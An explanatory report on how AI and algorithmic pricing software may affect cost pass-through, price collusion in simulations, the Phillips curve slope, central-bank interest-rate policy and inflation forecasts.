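Effects that pass through American producers take nine to twelve months to build up. A shop's software can't respond to a supplier's price increase before it happens unless the software predicts it. If manufacturers and wholesalers also used pricing software, each step in the supply chain might take less time, but fixed-price contracts would still last as long.

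### The same price rise as a quarter, half or all of the tariff

Pass-through measured in percentages can look low even when sellers pass on every dollar of a cost increase. Suppose a shop buys an imported chair for $50 and sells it for $100. A 20% tariff adds $10 to the shop's cost. If the shop raises the price to $110, customers pay the whole tariff, but the price has risen by only 10%, so pass-through in percentage terms is one half.

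In the United States, Cavallo and colleagues estimate percentage pass-through of 24% after seven months. Assuming that imports cost retailers half the final price, they calculate that consumers bore at most 43% of the tariff. A Federal Reserve note (2026) covering roughly the same period finds a much larger effect, matching full dollar-for-dollar pass-through after seven months.

The two results differ partly because they depend on how much of the final price is import cost. If import cost were a quarter of the final price instead of half, a percentage pass-through of 24% would mean that customers paid nearly the whole tariff. The two studies also use different price data, which may explain some of the gap.

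Neither result fits a market where sellers apply a constant markup, because prices would then rise by more than the cost. The constant-elasticity examples are therefore a poor guide to these retailers, at least over seven months. The results are weaker evidence about software, because percentage pass-through can change just because a shop starts selling goods with a smaller import content.

### When costs fall

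Drivers often suspect that petrol prices rise quickly when oil gets more expensive and fall slowly when it gets cheaper. In the headphone example, two-thirds of any cost change reaches customers, whether costs rise or fall, so any difference must come from something else, such as customers shopping around less once prices start falling.

Canada's tariffs are a useful test of whether prices fall as quickly as they rise, because the same cost went up and then came down. The tariffs' effect on prices took 105 days to reach 6%, and had shrunk to 1.2% four months after the tariffs ended. The retailers therefore reversed most of the increase in about the time they had taken to make it. The appliance and electronics chains, which had raised prices quickly, also cut them quickly, while a household-goods chain had undone only about half of its increase by the end of December. However, these retailers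 had passed on only part of the tariffs, and shoppers knew when the tariffs had ended. Retailers might take longer to pass on a fall in a wholesale price that customers don't hear about.

Simple pricing rules can unintentionally pass all of a cost increase on to customers but none of a later decrease. Suppose two online sellers each buy headphones for 30 euros and match each other's price, but never charge less than cost plus 5 euros. Both charge 35 euros. If the cost rises to 35, both programs immediately raise the price to 40, the new minimum. When the cost falls back to 30, the minimum returns to 35, but both prices stay at 40 because each program is still matching the other.

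One seller with a different rule is enough to end this. If it undercuts its rival by 10 cents every hour, the price is back at 35 in about two days. Software can therefore slow or speed up price cuts, depending on the rules sellers choose. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, warnings against price wars steered sellers away from undercutting.

The evidence from real software is also mixed. If RealPage's program softened rent decreases, as the US Justice Department alleged, rents would fall more slowly. The German petrol stations' greater readiness to match a price cut would make prices fall faster once one station had cut, but it might also discourage either station from cutting first.

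### Programs that learn while costs and demand change

Tadigotla simulated a fall in costs in a market with two sellers. Both used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in most of these studies, and chose from prices 0.15 apart. After 150,000 periods of training, the cost of each unit dropped from 1.00 to 0.70. When both sellers repriced every period and saw each other's latest price, one seller's price fell by 56% of the saving on average and the other's by 44%.

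Competing sellers in this market would have cut their prices from 1.50 to 1.20, passing on the whole cost saving. A single owner would have cut prices from 1.95 to 1.80, passing on half, about as much as the programs did. These two results match partly because the price list is coarse. With finer steps, the single owner would pass on only about a quarter. Still, the programs passed on much less of the saving than competing sellers would have.

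Tadigotla also varied how old each seller's information about its rival was (one or four periods) and how often it could reprice (every period or every third). Customers were worse off than under competition in all 16 versions of the market. With 60 simulated markets per version, the experiment didn't detect whether old information made slow repricing better or worse for customers, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a real effect. Most of the programs were still changing their prices late in the test, long after the cost had fallen. The experiment included no cost increases, so it can't show whether the programs would have passed those on more fully than the decrease.

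Random changes in costs do not seem to stop pricing programs from learning to charge high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) reports that Ballestero found this for sellers that take turns setting prices.

Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied steady inflation instead of a single shock. Their two programs used a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. In each of 400,000 periods, costs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing by one month's inflation, taken from the records of ten countries between 2000 and 2015. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Over 50 runs, it averaged 0.27 without inflation and 0.32 with it, a small effect on the researchers' scale.

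Tinoco and colleagues conclude that inflation makes markets with pricing programs less competitive, but their set-up builds in much of the pass-through. The programs chose a percentage to add to the current cost, usually about 60%, rather than the price itself. A program that keeps adding 60% raises its price by 1.60 whenever its cost rises by 1.00, without learning anything about inflation. If a program had to choose the price itself, its price might lag behind its costs. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a cut in only two of the 50 runs, so there is little sign that the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

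Ye's own simulations deal with demand, and they give reason to doubt that smarter software makes prices more flexible. Two Q-learning programs sold identical products, so the cheaper seller got every customer. Both programs had information on the strength of demand before setting prices. When they gave future profits a lot of weight, they usually charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak.

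When they gave the future less weight, they charged less in booms than in slumps, because undercutting is more profitable when there are more customers to win. Suppose buyers want 10 − *p* units at price *p* in normal times and 14 − *p* in a boom, and the product costs nothing to make. At a price of 5, each of two sellers earns 12.50 in normal times and could gain almost another 12.50 by charging slightly less than its rival. At the same price in a boom, the gain would be almost 22.50. If the fear of a price war is only just enough to prevent undercutting in normal times, the sellers have to lower their boom price to about 2.10 to bring the gain from undercutting back down to 12.50.

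The constant price depends on what the programs remember. Ye's programs remembered past prices but not how strong demand had been at the time. When Ye added past demand to their memory, they still kept prices high, but the usual pattern of prices changed. The results also depended on both sellers seeing demand. When only one could, the other treated its low boom prices as undercutting, and the resulting price wars left prices low at all times.

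American landlords who used rental software cut rents in the recession and raised them in the recovery, the opposite of what Ye's programs did. Ye suggests that the rental market is more competitive than a market with two sellers. Software that follows demand closely in a market with many sellers might therefore hold prices steady, or even move them against demand, in a market with only two.

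## What AI pricing does to inflation and interest-rate policy

Central banks care more about how strongly overall inflation reacts to changes in costs or spending than about how one shop passes on a cost. The slope of the Phillips curve measures that reaction. Pricing software could make the curve steeper by letting firms change prices more often, or flatter by tying each firm's price more closely to its rivals' prices.

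### A formula for the slope

Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, writes the slope as a product of four terms:

slope = ((1 − *θ*) / *θ*) × (1 − *βθ*) × (1 − Ω) × Θ

The slope is the rise in one quarter's inflation, in percentage points, when firms' marginal costs are 1% above normal relative to prices and expected inflation stays the same. The symbols mean the following:

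- *θ* is the share of prices that firms leave unchanged in a quarter.
- *β* is how much firms value next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. Economists usually set it at about 0.99.
- Ω, between 0 and 1, is strategic complementarity, the weight a firm gives to its rivals' prices instead of its own costs.
- Θ, which is at most 1, is lower when marginal cost depends on how much a firm produces. A firm that raises its price sells less, and if producing less makes its last unit cheaper, it needs a smaller increase.

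The first term describes how far the average price moves. Suppose every firm that resets its price wants to end up 1% above the average. If a quarter of prices change, the average rises too, so those firms have to raise their prices a little more to end up 1% above it. The average ends up a third of a percent higher (0.25 / 0.75). If 40% of prices change, it ends up two-thirds of a percent higher (0.40 / 0.60).

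The second term is the weight a firm gives to today's costs when it sets a price. If the firm expects the price to last a year, it considers costs over the whole year, so today's costs get a weight of only 26%. If it expects the price to last seven or eight months, the weight is 41%.

More frequent repricing therefore raises the slope in two ways. With *β* at 0.99, Ω at 0 and Θ at 1, a fall in *θ* from 0.75 to 0.60 raises the slope from 0.086 to 0.271. The last column of the table shows how closely firms would have to follow their rivals to bring the slope back to 0.086.

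| Share of prices unchanged each quarter (*θ*) | Average life of a price | Slope | Ω that would cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 months | 0.086 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7.5 months | 0.271 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 6 months | 0.505 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 2.258 | 0.96 |

An Ω of 0.68 means a firm's price depends strongly on its rivals' prices. If the firm's costs rose by 10% and its rivals' prices didn't change, it would raise its own price by only 3.2%. With an Ω of 0.96, it would raise its price by 0.4%.

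A *θ* of 0.60 is plausible. Gautier and colleagues found that 15.7% of euro-area prices changed in January 2023, the peak month, and a full quarter at that rate would give a *θ* of 0.60. The pre-2020 rate of 8.2% a month gives 0.77.

### Which price changes to count

The formula assumes that a firm reconsiders its costs each time it changes a price. But a hotel program that raises a room rate every Friday and cuts it every Monday makes about a hundred changes a year, and none of them has to reflect the cost of cleaning the room. The rise in British hotels' monthly price changes, from 15% to 80%, therefore can't be used directly in the formula.

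On euro-area supermarket websites, 9.5% of food prices changed in an average week between April 2023 and December 2024, or 5.5% excluding temporary changes. If the changes fall on products at random, *θ* is 0.27 and the slope is 1.9 with temporary changes included, compared with 0.48 and 0.57 without them. Whether a researcher counts temporary changes therefore affects the slope more than the fall in *θ* from 0.75 to 0.60 does.

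### The terms that could offset faster repricing

Lenzu suggests that AI might raise Ω because large firms adopt it first, which may concentrate markets further, and because software makes it easier to track rivals' prices. Lenzu also cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues as evidence, since programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement are responding to each other.

This last link is weak. Ω describes how a price moves rather than how high it is, and two sellers can charge far too much while still passing on every cost increase. The programs in Tinoco and colleagues' simulations did roughly that, because they added a percentage to their current cost. A program that copies the cheapest rival would have an Ω of 1 even if the rival's price were competitive.

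Ω could also fall if AI makes it easier for customers to compare prices and for new sellers to enter, because each firm would then be less able to keep its price in line with its rivals' when its costs change. Lenzu expects the balance to differ between industries, and no study has yet measured it for firms that adopted pricing software.

The other two terms matter less for pricing. Better forecasts could raise *β*, the weight firms give the future, while uncertainty about what AI will do to their market could lower it. But even if *β* fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the slope at a *θ* of 0.75 would rise only from 0.086 to 0.096. Θ depends on how firms produce. If software and shared data let them expand cheaply, Θ moves closer to 1 and the curve gets steeper.

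The familiar Phillips curve relates inflation to output instead of costs. Lenzu converts the cost-based slope to an output-based one by multiplying it by how much marginal cost rises when output is 1% above normal. Pricing software may reduce that rise in cost. For example, a theme park that lowers its price on a quiet Tuesday can draw visitors away from a full Saturday and serve more people without hiring anybody. Prices could then follow costs more closely while inflation reacted no more to a boom than before.

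This may help explain why economists disagree about whether the curve is flat. According to a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, earlier research found very small slopes, but newer work finds a steep curve.

AI can also raise inflation in ways that look like a steeper Phillips curve, even if no firm changes how it sets prices. Spending on data centres bids up the price of chips and skilled labour, and firms may become less productive for a while as they reorganise around the new technology. Both raise costs at a given level of output, so inflation would be higher than a central bank's usual estimates imply. Lenzu therefore wants central banks to rely more on data about costs and pricing, and less on the historical relation between output and inflation.

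### What a steeper curve means for interest rates

The table assumes that marginal costs rise or fall by 1% for each 1% rise or fall in output, and that expected inflation doesn't change. It applies the two slopes from the formula to a central bank that wants lower inflation, and to one that faces a sudden 2% rise in firms' costs, perhaps from energy. Inflation is shown at an annual rate.

| | Slope of 0.086 | Slope of 0.271 |
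|---|---|---|
| Fall in output that lowers inflation by 1 point for a quarter | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Rise in inflation when costs jump by 2% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Fall in output that cancels this rise | 2% | 2% |

With the steeper curve, the bank can bring down inflation caused by too much spending while losing about a third as much output, and so fewer jobs. But the cost increase raises inflation three times as much. Fully offsetting that inflation takes the same 2% fall in output in both columns, because the steeper curve increases the effects of the cost increase and the fall in output on inflation by the same proportion.

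If a central bank did not raise interest rates in response to the cost increase, inflation would be higher but would subside sooner, since firms would finish raising their prices earlier. Interest rates take many months to affect prices, so a rate rise might take effect only when the burst of inflation was nearly over. Savagar and colleagues therefore doubt that faster pass-through necessarily leaves central banks with a worse trade-off between inflation and jobs. According to the Liberty Street Economics post, however, a central bank has to act more forcefully to keep inflation near its target, because inflation rises faster in booms and falls faster in recessions.

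If firms respond to extra spending mostly by raising prices, interest rates also become a weaker tool for creating jobs. A rate cut in a recession then adds less to output and more to inflation.

These examples treat every firm alike. If nine of ten equal shops have a *θ* of 0.75 and the tenth buys software that lowers its own to 0.25, their average slope rises from 0.086 to 0.30. That overstates the lasting change, because the fast shop's price soon catches up with its costs and then adds nothing more to inflation, while the other nine continue at their old pace. Lenzu's version of the formula for a mixed economy accounts for this by including whether the fastest firms are the ones whose costs are still ahead of their prices. So when only a few industries adopt AI pricing, inflation may jump more in the first months after a shock without becoming much more sensitive after that.

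### The San Francisco Fed's estimate

In May 2026, Avaradi and colleagues published the only direct estimate of how AI pricing changes the effect of interest rates on prices. They used job advertisements to measure each American industry's share of AI pricing jobs and matched the shares to industry price indices from 2010 to 2019.

Like Adams and colleagues in their work on share prices, they looked only at surprises in the Federal Reserve's announcements and removed the part that earlier economic data could have predicted. They then estimated how far each industry's prices moved in each quarter for three years after a surprise.

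Two years after an unexpected interest-rate rise of one percentage point, prices were an extra 0.17% lower in an industry whose share of AI pricing jobs was 1.7 percentage points above average. The gap was largest after about ten quarters. Avaradi and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant but economically small.

The effect is even smaller for rate surprises of realistic size. Between 2010 and 2019, the Federal Reserve moved its rate in quarter-point steps that markets had mostly expected. An unexpected quarter-point increase would lower prices by about an extra 0.04%.

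The estimate is weak evidence about today because the data end before most of the adoption and before firms could let a language model set prices. The estimate might also have little to do with software, because industries with many AI pricing jobs, such as transport and finance, differ from others in many ways. For example, demand for what they sell may fall more when borrowing gets expensive.

The gap grows for two and a half years, which also looks more like a lasting difference in demand than faster repricing. If one industry had a *θ* of 0.60 and another 0.75, and both had to adjust to the same change in costs, the first would be furthest ahead after about three quarters, when it had reset 78% of its prices and the other 58%. After ten quarters they would be only five points apart. Interest rates affect costs gradually, which would delay the peak, but probably not to two and a half years.

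Share prices also cast doubt on the idea that AI pricing mainly makes prices more flexible. Adams and colleagues found that the shares of firms with more AI pricing reacted more strongly to interest-rate surprises, even after controlling for how often firms changed prices. They cite Gorodnichenko and Weber, who found that the shares of firms with flexible prices react less to such surprises. If AI pricing mainly made prices more flexible, the shares of firms that used it more should have reacted less. Investors were therefore probably reacting to something else, such as how well the firms knew their customers or how cyclical their business was.

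### When inflation itself speeds up repricing

So far *θ* has been fixed, but firms reprice more often when inflation is high. *The Inflation Accelerator* (Blanco, Boar and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the American economy in which the share of prices that change depends on inflation. In its data, about 25% of prices changed each quarter when inflation was low, about 40% in the early 1980s and about 50% after the pandemic.

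Each firm in the model sells many products and decides how many prices to change, but not which ones. It can change about a quarter of them for free, and each additional change costs more than the last. When inflation is higher, firms change more of their prices, which raises inflation further.

The loop is weak when inflation is low. Inflation is roughly the share of prices that change multiplied by the average size of the change, so extra price changes add nothing if increases and cuts cancel out. At 8% annual inflation, 37% of prices change each quarter in the model, and the average change is an increase of about 5%. Resetting another 1% of prices then adds about 0.05 points to that quarter's inflation, or 0.2 points at an annual rate.

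Blanco and colleagues estimate that the slope was about 0.02 in the 1990s and reached 0.13 in the high-inflation years of the 1970s and 1980s. It rose from 0.02 at the start of 2019 to 0.10 at the start of 2022. Without the feedback loop, it would never have exceeded 0.04. Their estimate of 0.02 is about a quarter of the 0.086 in the first table because they assume that a firm's marginal cost rises with its output, which amounts to a Θ of 0.25.

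To cut inflation by one percentage point over a year, the central bank in the model had to reduce output by 2.7% before the pandemic but by only about 0.6% at the 2022 peak. A cost increase of the same size also raises inflation far more in the model if it arrives in early 1980, when inflation was 11.7%, than in early 1995, when it was 2.8%.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. When Blanco and colleagues let each product's circumstances vary at random, the slope still rose about fivefold, but it ranged only from 0.01 to 0.055. The main version of their model also predicts that firms repriced less after the pandemic than they actually did.

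In the model, firms change more of their prices without becoming greedier. Savagar and colleagues connect this mechanism with pricing software, but they describe it as firms raising markups more aggressively in a "self-fulfilling cycle". Blanco and colleagues, however, find that a central bank can rule out self-fulfilling inflation with a wider range of interest-rate policies when the share of prices that change can vary than when it is fixed.

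The model includes the cost of changing prices, which software reduces, but not pricing software itself. The next table shows the effect in the model of halving that cost while everything else stays the same.

| Steady inflation rate | Prices changed each quarter | With half the cost | Slope | With half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 27% | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 8% | 37% | 41% | 0.057 | 0.102 |

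At 2% inflation the cheaper technology has almost no effect on the slope, while at 8% it nearly doubles it. Avaradi and colleagues studied a decade of low inflation, so their data would show little of such an effect. The same limitation applies to Lombardelli and Patel's finding that the slope has barely changed.

Software might instead lead firms to change prices more often whatever the inflation rate, as when a shop lets a program review every price each night. The curve would then be steeper when inflation is low too, and economists would have a better chance of noticing the change before the next surge.

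### Price rises that travel down the supply chain

*Pricing cascades*, an article for the European Central Bank by Ghassibe and Nakov (2026), adds the supply links between firms. A mill, a bakery and a café illustrate them. Energy makes up 40% of the mill's costs. Flour makes up 50% of the bakery's costs and energy 15%, while bread makes up 50% of the café's costs and energy 10%. Each firm changes its price only when its costs have risen by at least 5%, and then raises it by the same percentage as its costs.

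| | Energy up 10% | Energy up 20% | Energy up 10%, all firms reprice at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's costs | +4%, price unchanged | +8%, raises price | +4%, raises price |
| Bakery's costs | +1.5%, price unchanged | +7%, raises price | +3.5%, raises price |
| Café's costs | +1%, price unchanged | +5.5%, raises price | +2.75%, raises price |

Doubling the shock takes the number of price rises from none to three. The bakery would have kept its old price if the mill had, since energy alone raises its costs by just 3%. Ghassibe and Nakov call this a pricing cascade. They subjected a model of the euro area with almost 40 sectors to the post-pandemic surge in demand, the fall in labour supply and the jump in food and energy prices. Inflation in the model rose to around 11%, as it did in reality, and firms changed prices more often. Models without links between sectors, or with a fixed frequency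 of price changes, matched the data less well.

Extra spending has the opposite effect in Ghassibe and Nakov's (2025) model. When demand rises, a bakery's costs go up only slowly because its suppliers are slow to raise their prices, so the bakery has less reason to raise its own. Their full study, *Business Cycles with Pricing Cascades*, concludes that supply chains leave central banks considerable power to stimulate output without much inflation.

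Pricing software would probably change both results. In the last column of the table, where every firm reprices after a 1% rise in costs, even the smaller energy shock reaches the café. Small shocks would no longer stop at the mill, so their effects would differ less from those of large shocks. Suppliers would also react sooner to extra demand, which would remove some of the delay that lets a rate cut raise output. Both changes depend on manufacturers and wholesalers using the software too.

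In Blanco and colleagues' model of the US economy, low interest rates account for almost all of the recent inflation surge. Ghassibe and Nakov attribute Europe's surge to supply shocks and reject both loose monetary policy and corporate greed as causes. The papers use different models of different economies, but neither model needs pricing software to produce a surge, so the speed at which firms repriced in 2022 is poor evidence that such software was already having an effect.

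### What households expect

The inflation that firms expect directly affects actual inflation. In the equation with Lenzu's slope, a quarter's inflation equals the slope times the percentage by which costs are above normal, plus 0.99 times the inflation that firms expect next quarter. If firms expected an annual rate one percentage point higher, inflation today would rise almost as much. With a slope of 0.086, costs would have to be 2.9% above normal to have the same effect. Households' expectations affect inflation less directly, when workers ask for higher wages or shoppers buy sooner to avoid a price rise.

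Lombardelli and Patel report that 44% of respondents to the Bank of England's household survey expected to pay more because of such pricing, 29% about the same and 8% less, while the rest were unsure. Ipsos conducts the survey online with a quota sample of people aged 16 to 75, according to the Bank of England's (2026) results for May.

Lombardelli and Patel take the answers as a sign that people think dynamic pricing raises prices on average, which may lead them to expect more inflation. The link to expected inflation is uncertain because "higher" could mean a single rise of 2% or prices that climb faster every year, and only the second is lasting inflation. The question also mentions the technology, so it may have drawn out a general dislike of it. Still, more than five times as many people expect to lose as to gain, a wide gap even for a loosely worded question.

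People also notice price rises more than price falls. If a yoghurt costs £2 on weekdays and £2.20 at weekends, its price rises and falls 52 times a year with no inflation. A shopper who remembers mainly the increases could easily believe that yoghurt keeps getting more expensive.

Food is the main worry because people buy it often and rely heavily on its price when they judge inflation. Lombardelli and Patel compared how often firms in each sector change prices with how much that sector shapes households' inflation expectations. Frequent repricing is still limited in most sectors that matter to expectations, but many food firms already change prices weekly or daily. Lombardelli and Patel fear that more volatile food prices could push expectations up step by step, even if average prices did not rise faster.

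Savagar and colleagues mention an opposing effect. If households expect inflation to become more erratic, they may save more as a precaution, and lower spending would hold prices down. They also cite Ricardo Reis's argument that otherwise temporary shocks last longer once people lose confidence that inflation will return to normal. A steep curve would then have a drawback as well as benefits, since faster pass-through might cause that loss of confidence. Nobody has yet measured how much of either effect comes from pricing software.

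Lombardelli and Patel think clear information would help, and give rail fares as an example. Passengers know that peak trains cost more and that fares drop again after rush hour, so they don't mistake the morning fare for inflation. A theme park whose prices depend on how many tickets it has sold can't publish a timetable of prices, because neither the park nor its visitors know in advance when the price will come down.

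## What the competing forecasts say and how large the effects could be

Forecasts of how AI pricing will affect inflation differ. Economists at the San Francisco Fed expect prices to react faster to interest rates, while Lombardelli and Patel expect more volatile prices but see little effect on inflation so far. Competition economists have reasons to expect markups to rise and stay higher, but shopping software could push them down. A rough estimate based on the margin studies suggests that AI pricing in a single industry, such as petrol, would have too small an effect on inflation to notice. The effect would matter only if rival sellers adopted pricing software across a large part of the economy.

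### Faster reactions to interest rates

Avaradi and colleagues forecast that if AI pricing keeps spreading, which they think likely, prices will react more strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates. A rate rise would then lower inflation more and cause fewer job losses.

The forecast is based on a very small effect, an estimated extra 0.17% fall in prices in industries whose share of AI pricing jobs was 1.7 percentage points above average. If the effect grew in proportion, an industry's share would have to be ten points above average for its prices to fall by an extra 1%. The share for the whole American economy was 3% in 2025. The forecast therefore holds only if adoption becomes much wider or the software changes prices more than the software of the 2010s did.

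Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, made a similar forecast in July. *Playing the long game* (Panetta, 2026) relies on the San Francisco estimate rather than a new measurement. Panetta reports that firms at a symposium in Rome in April agreed that digital tools let them adjust prices much faster. But he also lists changes that could weaken the effect of interest rates. For example, pensioners borrow less, and firms that invest in cyber security for strategic reasons may do so whatever the interest rate. He expects the effect of interest rates to become less predictable.

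Automation may also have the opposite effect, making inflation react less to unemployment. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), cites work by Basso and Rachedi on industrial robots. Where firms used more robots, inflation in local goods and services reacted 15 to 17% less to unemployment, because workers who fear replacement ask for smaller raises. By Lenzu's slope formula, a fall from 75% to 73% in the share of prices that firms leave unchanged each quarter would cancel this effect.

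### More volatile prices, but no extra inflation yet

Lombardelli and Patel expect prices to change faster and differ more between customers as pricing software spreads. They do not expect this to raise inflation by itself, partly because flexible prices help firms fill spare capacity. For example, a hotel with fixed costs of 6,000 euros a night needs 100 euros a room to cover them if it fills 60 rooms, but only 80 if lower prices on quiet nights raise the average to 75 rooms.

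A hotel will pass on a cost saving only if its rivals force it to. Lombardelli and Patel accept this and say that markups could rise where competition is weak and fall where it is strong. Their forecast is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both outcomes.

Their main evidence, that British hotel prices have kept pace with those of other services, could miss a fairly large effect. If software had raised hotel prices by 12% over twenty years, as in the earlier example of a hotel whose margin rises by 15%, the increase would have averaged less than 0.6% a year.

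### Markups that stay higher

Brown and MacKay's model gives competition economists a reason to expect higher markups to last. In the model, a seller that changes its prices more slowly than its rival would earn less if it matched the rival's speed, so it stays slow and both sellers' prices stay above the competitive benchmark. The model predicts a higher price level but no continuing inflation. It fits petrol stations better than online shops, where new sellers can enter easily.

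*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) goes further and forecasts that AI could raise US inflation by one percentage point or more over the next ten years. In the model, AI lowers firms' costs by making them more productive. But it also lets them charge higher markups, makes computing power and energy scarcer, and sets off an investment boom, which together raise inflation by more than the lower costs reduce it.

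Abo-Zaid built an index of AI activity from patents, investment, data centres and the use of AI equipment, and estimated how American inflation moved with it between 2007 and 2025. With the full index, AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation on average. The estimate was close to 1 point with a measure based only on AI equipment and software, and statistically indistinguishable from zero with patents alone. Because the result depends so much on the choice of index, it is weak support for a ten-year forecast. AI activity also grew fastest in the last years of the data, when the pandemic and high energy prices had pushed up inflation, and statistical controls may not remove all of their effect.

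The part about pricing is weaker still. The model behind the ten-year forecast combines markups and other cost pressures in a single term, so it can't be used to work out how much of the extra point comes from pricing. As evidence that AI raises markups, Abo-Zaid cites Adams and colleagues, who found only a small effect on markups, and only among mid-sized firms. Abo-Zaid also cites Tinoco and colleagues, whose programs set prices by adding a percentage to their costs, which made them almost certain to pass on inflation.

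### Shopping agents that compare offers

Lombardelli and Patel point out that customers already use AI shopping assistants to find bargains. If that makes customers more willing to switch sellers, firms can't charge as much above cost.

Suppose a shop buys an item for 75 euros and loses 4% of its sales for every 1% it adds to the price. Its most profitable price is 100 euros, which is the cost multiplied by 4/3. If shopping agents raise the loss to 5%, the most profitable price falls to 93.75 euros, which is the cost multiplied by 5/4.

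This forecast depends on who uses the agents and whether shops can recognise them. Lombardelli and Patel think the benefits go mostly to digitally savvy shoppers. A shop that can identify these shoppers might charge them 93.75 euros and keep charging everyone else 100 euros or more.

Sellers can also make comparison harder. Lombardelli and Patel cite a 2009 study by Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, who found that a price search engine made buyers of some computer parts extremely sensitive to price, and that shops responded with tactics that made their offers hard to compare. If a shop publishes its prices in a form that customers' agents can easily read, its rivals' pricing programs can read them too, making it easier for sellers to match each other's prices.

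No study in this literature has yet estimated how much shopping agents have lowered prices, so while they plausibly do lower them, the size of the effect is a guess.

### Turning margins into inflation

The margin studies can be converted into an effect on consumer prices by multiplying three numbers:

rise in consumer prices = share of spending affected × margin as a share of the price × rise in the margin

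The formula assumes that costs stay the same and people keep buying the same things. In the earlier petrol example, a 15% rise in the margin added 1.2% to the price. If petrol is 3.5% of spending, that raises consumer prices by 0.04%. Statistical offices usually publish inflation to one decimal place, so rounding could hide the increase even if every station raised its margin in the same year.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The price rises for petrol, rents and online shops come from the studies in earlier sections, although petrol's 8% margin is illustrative. All the shares of spending and everything in the last two rows are also illustrative.

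| Case | Change in price | Share of spending | Change in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | +1.2% | 3.5% | +0.04% |
| Flats whose landlords use the same rent software | +1.4% | 0.8% | +0.01% |
| Online shops that reprice at different speeds | +5.2% | 10% | +0.52% |
| Broad case: margins worth 25% of the price rise by 10% | +2.5% | one-third | +0.83% |
| Shopping agents: sales lost per 1% price rise go from 4% to 5% | −6.25% | one-third | −2.08% |

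The rent figure assumes that rents are 8% of spending and that landlords use the software for a tenth of rented homes. The online shop figure is the largest of the three from studies, but it comes from a simulation. It also describes retailers that already had the software in 2018, so much of that increase would already be in today's prices and would not add to future inflation.

If firms in the broad case raised their margins over three years, inflation would be about 0.28 percentage points higher in each of those years. If they spread the same increase over ten years, inflation would be only 0.08 points higher each year.

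A 10% rise in margins would make a big difference to most firms' profits. Suppose a shop sells goods for 100 euros, pays 75 for them, spends 20 on wages and rent and keeps 5. If it raises its price to 102.50 and loses no customers, its profit rises by half, from 5 to 7.50. In the broad case, firms that account for a third of all spending would have to achieve something similar. The pricing suppliers in the US Federal Trade Commission's study claimed margin gains of only 1 to 4%, even though they have an incentive to exaggerate. The broad case is therefore better read as an estimate of how large the effect could be than as a likely outcome.

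Shopping agents could easily reverse the price increase. In the example of the shop that pays 75 euros, if customers become more sensitive to price, so that each 1% increase loses the shop 4.3% of its sales instead of 4%, its best price falls by 2.50 euros. That would cancel the whole increase in the broad case.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore matters most. The next table shows the effect of changing one input of the broad case at a time.

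| Input | Low value | High value | Rise in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the margin | 4% | 15% | 0.33% to 1.25% |
| Margin as a share of the price | 8% | 50% | 0.27% to 1.67% |
| Share of spending affected | 3.5% | 60% | 0.09% to 1.50% |

The share of spending has the widest range, and surveys of adoption are not enough to determine it. If margins rise only where competing sellers have all adopted algorithmic pricing, as with German petrol, the relevant figure is how much people spend in those markets.

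If each market has two sellers and a third of all sellers adopt the software independently, both sellers have it in only a ninth of markets. Consumer prices then rise by 0.28% in total instead of 0.83%. If two-thirds of sellers adopt it, prices rise by 1.1% in total.

The same arithmetic shows how much margins would have to rise for pricing alone to produce the extra inflation Abo-Zaid forecasts. If extra inflation builds up steadily from zero to one point over ten years, prices end up about 5% higher than otherwise. If margins are 25% of the price, they would have to rise by 20% across the whole economy, or by 60% if only a third of spending were affected. They would then have to keep rising for inflation to stay a point higher. Even with all three high values in the table, consumer prices rise by only 4.5%. Most of Abo-Zaid's extra inflation would therefore have to come from costs and investment.

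### Why officials are arguing about data centres

The public debate over AI and inflation has little to do with pricing software. At a Federal Reserve conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh spoke about faster growth, job losses and a possible fall in share prices, but did not mention inflation (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for rising prices, because it has sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, copper and electricity. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record.

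Warsh previously argued that AI will let the economy grow faster without more inflation, leaving room for lower interest rates. Cingari (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that he compared the present with the late 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan kept policy looser than standard rules suggested while productivity rose and prices stayed stable. He has since become more cautious. At the conference he described scenarios that Fed staff had begun to prepare, calling them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). They range from lasting growth with nearly full employment to a slump after AI investments disappoint.

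American productivity has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. But the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), so it is hard to say how much of it is due to AI. Early this year, the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* reported that most studies of the whole economy had found little sign that AI was affecting productivity.

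In a September speech, reported in Nordqvist (2026), *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*, Panetta argued that investment can raise prices until supply catches up, and that productivity may lower inflation later. The timing of that fall depends partly on workers. If they expect higher pay, they may spend more straight away, which adds to inflation, but if they fear for their jobs, they may save more, and cheaper production could lower inflation sooner.

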